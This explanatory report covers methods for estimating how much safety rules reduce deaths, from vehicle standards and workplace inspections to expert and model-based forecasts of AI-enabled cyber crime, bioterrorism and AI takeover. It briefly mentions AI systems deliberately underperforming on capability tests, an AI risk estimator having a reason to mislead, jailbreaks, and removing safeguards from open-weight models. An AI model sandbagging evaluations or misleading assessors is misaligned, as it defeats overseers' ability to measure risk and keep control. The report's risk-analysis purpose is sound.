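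NHTSA forecast a much smaller benefit for its stability control rule than for the technology itself. It expected stability control to save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every vehicle had it. But based on carmakers' plans, it expected 71% of 2011 models to have stability control without a rule, so it attributed only the remaining 1,547 to 2,534 lives saved a year to the rule.

### How NHTSA counts lives saved

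Nobody can count the people who would have died without a safety device, so NHTSA starts from the people who died despite having one. If the device prevents a share E of deaths and F of its users died, those F people are the share 1 − E that it failed to save. This gives:

lives saved = F × E / (1 − E)

Seat belts reduce the risk of death in the front seat of a car by 45%, according to the National Safety Council's *Seat Belts*. If 10,000 belt wearers die, they are 55% of the roughly 18,200 who would have died without belts, so belts saved about 8,200 lives. This number is calculated from the observed deaths and depends heavily on the efficacy estimate. An efficacy of 35% would give about 5,400 lives saved, and 55% would give about 12,200.

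The 45% comes from comparing people who sat in the same car in the same crash, one with a belt and one without. This removes the effect of differences between careful and careless drivers. But only survivors can falsely tell the police that they were wearing a belt, which makes belts look more effective than they are. NHTSA corrects its estimate for this. Safe Home Alabama's *Lives Saved in 2015 by Restraint Use* reports the agency's calculation that belts saved 13,941 lives that year.

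NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) applied the formula to single-vehicle crashes. In 2015, such crashes killed 1,411 people in cars with standard stability control and 861 in light trucks with it. Kahane's efficacy figures of 37.8% for cars and 55.9% for light trucks give estimates of 857 and 1,091 lives saved, or 1,949 when added before rounding. The estimate for all five years was 7,024. These estimates are probably too low because they exclude vehicles with optional stability control and crashes between vehicles.

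Crash records also allow a rough check of the 2007 forecast for stability control. About 9,800 people died in 2015 in the kinds of crash that NHTSA counted, 6,200 of them in vehicles without the system. It would have saved 38% to 56% of those 6,200, depending on the mix of cars and trucks. Adding the lives it did save, with an allowance for vehicles where it was optional, gives a total of roughly 4,900 to 6,500 lives saved a year. That overlaps the lower part of the forecast range, whose bottom end also counted only single-vehicle crashes.

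NHTSA used the same approach to reach its much larger totals. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane combined the measured effectiveness of each technology in a model that estimates how many people would have died without any of them. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019.

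It is harder to establish how much of this the standards caused, because carmakers install some equipment voluntarily. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (the federal motor vehicle safety standards), credited the standards with 63% of the net benefits. They assumed that the share of new vehicles that had the equipment just before NHTSA proposed each rule would never have risen without the rule. If 30% of cars had the equipment then and all of them have it now, the rule gets credit for the other 70%.

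That assumption is generous to the rule. About 29% of 2006 models had stability control. If analysts froze the share there, the rule would get credit for 71 of every 100 vehicles that have it now. With the carmakers' plans as the baseline, as in the 2007 forecast, it gets credit for 29. The difference is a factor of about two and a half, and crash records can't settle it because nobody observed the market without the rule. (Carmakers may also have made some of those plans because they expected a rule.)

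### Automatic emergency braking

The baseline is an even bigger problem for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. In 2024 NHTSA required it on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029 and forecast that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

The rule's future is uncertain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, challenged it in court. In April, Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the lawsuit and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure whether the rule would take effect. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. It explained in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had progressed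 less than expected and that 2025 models had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this an "unnecessary delay". If the forecast is right, building two model years of cars to the lower standard would lead to at least 720 more deaths over those cars' lifetimes, or fewer if many of them met the new standard early.

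Most new cars already have some form of automatic braking. Twenty carmakers voluntarily promised to install it, and they met the last part of that promise in 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from IIHS, an insurers' research institute. The rule's benefit therefore has to come from better systems, so evaluators will have to compare good systems with mediocre ones, and that difference will be smaller than the difference between having automatic braking and not having it. National death totals won't reveal the effect. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports an estimated 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, down 6.7% from the year before. A saving of 360 lives is about 1% of that total, too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes.

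### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

Peltzman (1975), in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, argued that drivers take more risks in safer cars because they are less likely to die in a crash, and that part of the extra danger falls on pedestrians. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from before the first federal standards in the 1960s and used it to project later rates without regulation. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, but the actual death rate was about what the model projected. Peltzman concluded that changes in driver behaviour had offset virtually all of the benefit. In this analysis, the standards saved some occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

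Peltzman's study was a before-and-after comparison with a projected trend, so any error in the projection became an error in the estimated effect. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had mixed vehicles the standards covered with ones they didn't, such as motorcycles. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior*, found some sign of riskier driving, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit of the standards.

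Seat-belt laws offer a better test because states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used data on belt use in every state. They looked at changes in belt use that the laws had caused, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make a direct comparison of belt use with deaths misleading. A law raised use by about 22 percentage points if the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they could fine the driver only after a stop for something else.

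They found that belt use reduced total deaths, and found no significant evidence of more careless driving. If belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but there was no measurable increase in those deaths. Belt laws did save significantly fewer lives than NHTSA's efficacy figures implied. One possible reason is that the people who start wearing a belt because of a law are not the ones most likely to crash.

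The results for stability control are similar. Kahane found that fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists were 4.7% more common with the system, relative to the control crashes, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Fatal multi-vehicle crashes in which the driver was at fault fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with much more reckless driving.

Other evidence supports Peltzman. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed drivers in Washington State and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. Drivers may respond more to equipment they notice, which could explain the result for antilock brakes but not for air bags. They can feel antilock brakes working, while Kahane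 observes that they are often unaware that stability control has activated. An analyst who adds a term for extra exposure to the formula for residual risk should probably give it a range from zero to well below the level that would cancel the whole safety benefit.

### Randomised workplace inspections

The best evidence that enforcement prevents injuries comes from California, where the workplace-safety regulator chose some of its inspections in high-hazard industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

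Levine and colleagues counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors penalise poor record-keeping, so an inspection can make an employer log more injuries even if fewer happen. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the control group. They found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

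In terms of the formula for residual risk, the trial measured what happens when a regulator raises compliance. It did not measure the effect of the safety standards themselves, because both groups had to obey the same ones. The results therefore don't show whether the total effect of the standards is much larger than 9.4%.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found a similar effect across the country. They studied a programme in which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect.

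The Californian trial provides convincing evidence about injuries but no useful information about deaths. If its 818 workplaces had 50 employees each and a death rate of 4 per 100,000 workers a year, they would have about eight deaths in five years, four in each group. A 9.4% cut would then prevent less than half a death.

### Aviation and chemical plants

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration then required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. By a commonly quoted count, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal accidents of this kind a year before the device and about 2 a year in the mid-1970s.

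The device probably helped, but these figures are weak evidence that it did. If each rate held for four years, there were 14 accidents before and 8 after, and chance would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in seven. There was also no comparison group. Air traffic controllers were getting their own low-altitude warnings in the same decade, and officials clarified the approach procedures that had confused the crew in Virginia.

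The evidence for chemical plants is weaker still. In 1992 OSHA issued its process safety management standard, which requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, maintain equipment and investigate incidents. OSHA forecast that after the first five years the standard would reduce deaths and injuries from accidents involving these chemicals by 80%, preventing 264 deaths and 1,534 injuries a year. Nobody can properly check this forecast because there is no matching count from before the standard. The main national record comes from accident histories that plants began filing with the EPA in 1999, and these went back only five years.

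The later record shows that a before-and-after comparison might have been misleading anyway. Plants reported 197 accidents to the EPA for 2004 and 123 for 2013, a fall of 38%, although the federal rules had no major change between those years. A new standard introduced in the middle of that period would have seemed to work well even if it had no effect.

### Forecasts and results across many rules

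A single rule can turn out better or worse than its forecast by luck, so it helps to look at many. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with later results for 28 environmental and workplace-safety rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3. (The station blackout rule, which cost three times its forecast, was not typical in this respect.)

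Total costs came out lower than forecast largely because the rules changed less than regulators expected. For EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of improvement were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to put guards on 1,000 machines at $500 each, but firms guard only 700. The cost is $350,000 instead of $500,000, and the benefit is also 30% below the forecast. Harrington and colleagues traced these errors to mistaken baselines and incomplete compliance, and warned that regulators had probably overestimated benefits as well.

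*Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (Harrington, 2006) compared forecast and actual benefit-cost ratios for 61 rules. The forecast ratio was about right for 16 rules, too low for 24 and too high for 21. Forecasts of both costs and benefits tended to be too high, so the errors partly cancelled in the ratio. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who only wants to know whether a rule is worth its cost, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to put the rule's effect into a risk model, because the model uses only the benefit.

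These reviews also cover only rules that someone could evaluate, mostly rules about frequent or measurable harms, so they give little indication of how accurate forecasts are for rare disasters.

### Events too rare to count

The number of accidents limits what any of these designs can detect. Suppose researchers compare two equal groups, one with a rule and one without, and want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rule halves the accident rate, they need to wait for about 46 accidents in the group without it. If it cuts the rate by 10%, they need about 1,500. Road crashes are common enough to reach those numbers quickly. But if the regulator in the earlier example ordered monthly tests at 50 of the hundred plants and left the other 50 alone, the second group would have one accident every forty years. Detecting the expected 60% cut would take nearly 1,200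 years.

Randomisation would not shorten the wait for enough accidents to analyse, because it removes bias without adding accidents to the data. Pooling records from many countries or decades adds accidents but mixes plants that differ in design and management, and the technology may be obsolete before the count is large enough. When an event has never happened, the baseline count is zero, so no study design can show a reduction.

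The usual alternative to counting disasters is to count more common events that precede them, such as failed barrier tests. This works only if the common events and the disasters share causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, although OSHA's process safety standard had applied there for more than a decade. In 2007 an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. Those injuries came mostly from accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, while the explosion began when operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid.

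## Models and expert forecasts of AI misuse

The catastrophes that worry AI regulators have not happened, and reports of smaller attacks rarely record whether AI contributed. Researchers who want to know how much a safety rule would reduce AI misuse therefore have little data, so they rely on experts, who either estimate the inputs to a risk model or forecast the final risk directly.

### SaferAI's six steps

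SaferAI published a method for building such models in December 2025, with computer crime as the first application. It describes each kind of attack with four quantities:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues work in six steps. They choose scenarios, break each one into these quantities, and estimate the quantities for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then choose measurements of AI ability, ask experts how each quantity would change as those measurements rise, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling.

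In the first step, SaferAI chose to model only nine of the 560 possible combinations of its categories of attacker, target and attack. These ranged from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to governments that steal secrets. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to make easier.

Most attacks have several stages, and the attacker must complete all of them. Experts estimate the chance of completing each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded, so multiplying their estimates doesn't require the stages to be independent.

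Murray and colleagues measure AI ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They rank the tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and ask the experts the same question about each: if this is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the system to complete this stage? The answers give a curve relating test performance to probability. An analyst can then read a new AI system's risk off the curve without consulting the experts again.

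Here is an invented example:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 6 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $21.6 million |

No single quantity rises by more than 25%, but the expected damage more than doubles.

### Where a required safeguard would enter

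A law might require AI companies to stop criminals from using their systems in attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest representing this kind of safeguard as the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI system. That probability should multiply only the damage that AI adds, because a group that can't use AI can still attack without it. If the safeguard blocks half the groups in the example, expected damage falls from $21.6 million to $15.8 million, a cut of 27%. A perfect safeguard would still leave $10 million in expected damage from attacks carried out without AI.

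The reduction in damage is smaller if blocked groups can switch to another AI system, such as one whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which lets anyone run it without the safeguards. If half of them switch, damage is $18.7 million, a 13% reduction. The evasion term in the formula for residual risk represents this switching.

Other rules would change other quantities. A rule requiring companies to keep backups reduces the damage per successful attack. A rule that makes one stage of an attack harder reduces the probability of success, by an amount that depends on whether attackers can bypass that stage.

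If every attack has to pass through the stage, halving its probability halves the chance of success. But suppose an attacker can get in by either of two routes, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 40% of the time. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70

A rule that halves the first route's success rate, from 50% to 25%, gives

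1 − (0.75 × 0.6) = 0.55

The rule cuts overall success by 21%, not by half. Blocking the first route completely would still leave the attacker a 40% chance.

Leaving out routes understates the risk and overstates the rule's effect. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they can't list every route, but for simplicity they give the unlisted ones a probability of zero. Suppose the attacker in the example has a third route that the analyst missed, and it works 20% of the time. The true chance of success is then 76% without the rule and 64% with it, a cut of 16%.

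The independence assumption can also matter. If both routes depend on the attacker's skill, the same people will tend to succeed at both, so the chance that at least one route works is below 70%. In the extreme case, everyone who could use the second route could also use the first. The chance of success is then 50% without the rule. If the rule halves the first route's success rate, it could lower that chance only to 40%, assuming those who can still use the second route do so. SaferAI's method can represent a shared cause as an extra variable, but the team left such variables out of its cyber models to keep them simple.

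### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated the risk in the nine scenarios at three levels of AI ability: no useful AI, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used. The best systems at the time solved 55% of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5% in the other.

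The October 2025 systems raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, and the hypothetical system raised the risk further. None of the four quantities consistently explained the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

AI appeared to reduce the risk in the other two scenarios, which were spying by the most capable governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools hinder skilled attackers. Another is that the result is partly an artefact of how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

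For all but one scenario, the "experts" who estimated the effect of AI were a language model playing five security specialists. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a low value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a high value of 15. Its mean, using the PERT weights described earlier, is 4. If the estimate with AI is 1.5, 2.2 and 3, the mean falls to 2.2 even though the most likely value has gone up. The risk model then shows AI reducing the risk only because the new range leaves out very high values.

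Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Little of the data they wanted is public, since criminals don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. The models also treat each stage as a complete success or failure and omit kinds of attack that don't exist yet. The nine scenarios cover only part of cyber crime, so adding up their costs would not give the total cost of cyber crime.

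The team did not quantify the effect of any safeguard. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because reports at the time suggested that determined people could get past most restrictions. They also leave out any new defences, because attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders. Murray and colleagues criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for not showing how much the companies' precautions reduce risk. Their own models don't yet include an estimate of this reduction either, although they have a place for one.

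The models show which stages AI helps with most, and Murray and colleagues hope that defenders will use this to set priorities. Those stages are a reasonable place to look for new weaknesses, but they aren't necessarily the best ones to regulate. Halving the probability of success at any necessary stage reduces the risk equally, whether or not AI had made that stage easier, so a regulator should also ask which stage can be made harder at the lowest cost.

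### How reliable the experts were

For the remaining scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, the team consulted human security specialists. It approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 best guesses, each with a range and a reason.

They followed a procedure called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first answers alone, so that confident colleagues can't influence the answer. A facilitator then helps the group compare answers and reasoning, each expert privately revises their estimates, and the organisers combine them. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding or bring out a fact that only one person knew. Revising in private makes it easier to keep an unpopular view.

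The procedure did not remove every problem. One expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagree with the rest of the group should probably be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Experts with a high correlation could still be wrong, because the whole group could err in the same direction.

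When the language model answered the same questions, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these quantities, the two sets of answers could produce increases in total risk that differed by more than a factor of ten. The language model also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI system that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if the system can also solve all the easier ones.

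SaferAI also tested one of its human reviewers by secretly changing three of the twelve baseline probabilities it gave the reviewer to check, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers can catch large errors on familiar subjects, but it doesn't show that anyone can accurately translate a test score into a rate of successful crime.

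The link between test scores and crime is the weakest part of the method, because an error in it can affect many inputs at once. If testers fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately does badly on the test, every estimate based on the score will be too low. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure in an event tree, and Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of it to matter more than any single input.

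They propose testing the method by publishing predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Security companies could also look for the predicted changes in real attacks. One of the models, for example, predicts a large rise in certain ransomware attacks once AI can solve every task in the harder benchmark. But such a rise would be hard to attribute to a particular AI system, because AI and crime are both changing quickly.

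### Controls inside the network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a model that includes defences from the start. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) would put attackers' abilities and defenders' controls into one Bayesian network. In its example of fraudulent emails, the chance that an employee opens a malicious message depends on how well the AI system writes, how well the email filter works, and other variables.

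Published experiments could supply some of the numbers. In one that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of people clicked on a link in targeted messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent messages. The experimenters also found that an AI filter caught 97.25% of fraudulent messages without blocking any genuine ones. If both results held in practice, the filter would reduce the click rate from 54% to 1.5%. If a rule led organisations that receive 60% of the messages to install it, the overall click rate would be about 22%.

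That calculation assumes the filter works as well on the messages most likely to fool people as on others, and that criminals don't change their messages to get past it. The second assumption is especially doubtful. Jackson and colleagues report that some highly accurate filters remain vulnerable to messages designed to evade them.

They also describe combining expert opinion with data by treating the opinion as a small number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks a control fails 10% of the time, and the analyst counts this opinion as 20 observations, equivalent to 2 failures in 20 trials. If the control then fails in 20 of 100 real tests, the combined estimate is 22 failures in 120, or 18%. The expert's opinion matters less as data accumulate. It is difficult to decide how many observations the opinion should count as. If it counted as 200, the combined estimate would be 13%.

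The Berkeley group built only small illustrative networks and did not estimate how much any control reduces risk. They found no standard way to turn AI test results into probabilities. Their proposal gives defences a more prominent place than SaferAI's cyber models do, but in both, the effect of a defence is an assumption until somebody measures it.

In September 2026 researchers from both groups published the workshop report on open problems in AI risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which kind of diagram suits which risk, how much detail a model needs, or how to check it. Modellers assume that inputs are independent partly because there are so many possible links between them. Five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and experts would have to estimate the strength of each link. Adding every link might introduce more uncertainty than it removed.

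The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models. A model for deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous may have to include every serious route to harm, because omitting any makes the total too low. A model for comparing safeguards mainly needs to be accurate about the routes those safeguards affect. Jackson and colleagues add that two models could disagree about the damage and still rank the same safeguard first, which would help a regulator choose between safeguards. This agreement is reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. If they all omit the same route, they may all rank first a safeguard that attackers can easily avoid.

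Workshop participants were also divided about using language models as experts. The models are cheap and can answer questions without fatigue, and people who understand both AI and a field such as biology are scarce. But an AI system that estimates the danger of AI might share the blind spots of the systems it is assessing, or even have a reason to mislead. Jackson and colleagues recommend more testing and human oversight.

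### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Another approach is to ask experts to estimate the final risk with and without a policy, without building a model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. They estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028.

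The median expert put this at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems. Some other AI abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

The questions about safeguards used a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert's forecasts were:

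| Assumption | Chance of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI has this ability | 1.25% |
| AI has this ability and the safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards cut the total risk by 68%, removing 89% of the risk that AI had added. The correct starting point for these reductions is 1.25%, because the more widely quoted 1.5% belongs to the other scenario.

The 0.4% figure also applies only with several safeguards in place at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's main findings list AI companies "implementing anti-jailbreaking measures" (protection against users who trick an AI system into ignoring its restrictions) and a "legal requirement" for companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen customers and orders. Its fuller description adds that the most advanced AI models would have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them and remove the protection.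 Modelers therefore can't use the 68% as the effect of mandatory screening alone.

The wording also describes the AI companies' protections as already in place, but for the screening companies it describes only a law. Experts had to decide for themselves how many companies would obey the law, how well screening would work, and whether buyers would go to a country without the law. Two experts could both answer 0.4% while disagreeing about all three.

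A fall in the median can also hide disagreement. Suppose three experts put the risk with AI at 0.1%, 1.25% and 5%. With safeguards, the second expert lowers the estimate to 0.4%, but the other two think the safeguards do nothing and keep theirs the same. The median falls by 68%, while the average falls by only 13%. This is an extreme example, but it shows why an analyst should calculate the reduction for each expert before combining the results.

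A forecaster who imagines a world in which the major economies require screening may also consider why they passed the law, which can confound the estimate of its effect. If a frightening incident prompted the law, the danger in that world may be higher than usual. If governments passed it because they had become more cautious generally, other precautions may explain part of the lower risk. To estimate the law's effect, the forecaster has to change only the law, as the do-operator does.

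If the safeguards cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, they would prevent about one epidemic every 120 years, which is too few to check the forecast by counting epidemics.

The researchers could check a different forecast. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. That might suggest the risk is nearer 1.5% than 0.3%, depending on whether success on the test translates into success in a laboratory.

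### Forecasts compared with a trial

A randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, provided some evidence on this. It gave 153 people with little experience eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use AI systems from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed.

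Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute had collected beforehand. The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted how many participants would complete all three main tasks:

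| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did slightly worse, with about four successes to the other group's five. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

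The trial had so few successes that it is better evidence about the overall success rate than about the effect of AI. It shows clearly that 27% was too high. But a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI could still have doubled a beginner's chances.

Laboratory knowledge did not seem to improve the predictions. The virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the tasks are for beginners. The superforecasters did best, though the groups were small and their differences weren't statistically significant. It would be risky to conclude from one trial that regulators should replace specialists with generalists.

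The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately had an only somewhat lower median, 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers was almost as spread out.

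Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers to questions about future trials also moved closer together, but this may be partly because they had seen each other's predictions as well as the results, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

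Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if a later trial found a large effect. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk estimate would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. The forecasters therefore expected a fivefold increase in beginners' success to roughly double the risk, whereas a model that treated this success as a necessary stage of every outbreak would show the risk rising fivefold. The smaller increase would make sense if these beginners accounted for only a third of the original risk. Their share would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, while laboratory accidents, trained attackers and other causes would contribute 0.2% throughout. A safeguard that stopped only beginners would not reduce those other risks.

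The two checks found that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test about laboratory problems, and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a real laboratory. Both errors are reasons for caution about SaferAI's method, which has to predict practical results from test scores. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise only from 7% in a 2026 laboratory trial to 11% in a 2030 one, which may underestimate AI again. Neither check tested their forecasts about safeguards, so the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is still a judgement.

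### Forecasting an effect and ranking a policy

In an expert elicitation by the research organisation RAND that compared 11 categories of law and policy, mandatory standards ranked among the least promising and voluntary standards among the most promising. This seems to conflict with the epidemic study, in which experts thought that a package with a mandatory part would remove most of the added risk.

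The epidemic forecasters estimated the probability of one outcome, assuming that particular measures had been adopted. RAND's categories were much broader. "Mandatory standards" could mean anything from screening DNA orders to completing paperwork, and an expert who likes one such rule may dislike most of the others. How promising a policy seems can also depend on whether a legislature would pass it and whether a regulator could enforce it.

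Both groups could therefore be right. Suppose a mandatory rule would cut a risk by 68% but has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary standard would cut it by 20% and has an 80% chance of adoption. The expected cut is about 7% for the mandatory rule and 16% for the voluntary standard. Someone deciding which policy to campaign for might sensibly prefer the voluntary standard, but a legislature that can pass the mandatory rule should compare 68% with 20%.

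Only the epidemic forecasts give a number that an analyst could put into a risk model. A ranking doesn't show whether the top policy would cut risk by 60% or 6%, or whether the bottom one would cut it at all.

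## Models of AI development under a limit on risk

The epidemic forecasts covered a single year. Loss of control over AI is harder to model because the danger would change from month to month as AI systems improve, and many proposed rules work by slowing that improvement. In September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Models of this idea treat catastrophe as a hazard that grows with the capability of AI systems and shrinks as researchers learn to make them safe.

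### From 75% to 40%

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supplied the numbers that these models use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed four ways for the US government to slow its leading AI companies:

- a temporary pause on improving the most capable systems;
- minimum shares of computing power (compute) for serving customers and for published safety research;
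- a ban on using AI systems less than about nine months old for AI research;
- a cap on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month.

To enforce the cap, independent assessors would judge each company's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its systems are safe enough.

They illustrated the cap with assumed figures, given "for the sake of example". Imaginary assessors judge that, at full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task, a period called the takeoff. The assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this takeoff at 75%. They think that with the cap, the US could reduce that chance to around 40% and still stay ahead of China.

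In cumulative hazard, the cut is 63%, from 1.386 to 0.511. The same proportional cut gives very different results from other starting points:

| Probability at full speed | Cumulative hazard | After a 63% cut | Probability with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.511 | 40% |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.106 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.039 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.019 | 1.9% |

The cap prevents 35 catastrophes per 100 imagined takeoffs in the first row and about 3 in the last. The lower rows are plausible. One group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5% to 10%, though for different events and periods.

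Lifland and colleagues say that the 40% means an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. That fits if the total hazard of 0.511 builds up over 18 months, which gives 0.95% a month for each company. But a monthly cap limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited, and a cap that slows development lengthens the period. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, each company would have to average 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. If all three ran at 1% throughout, the total probability would reach 59%.

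Even 1% a month is a very high risk by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues point out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is nearly 14,000 times as high, and the outcome would be much worse.

### Operating a system and advancing to a stronger one

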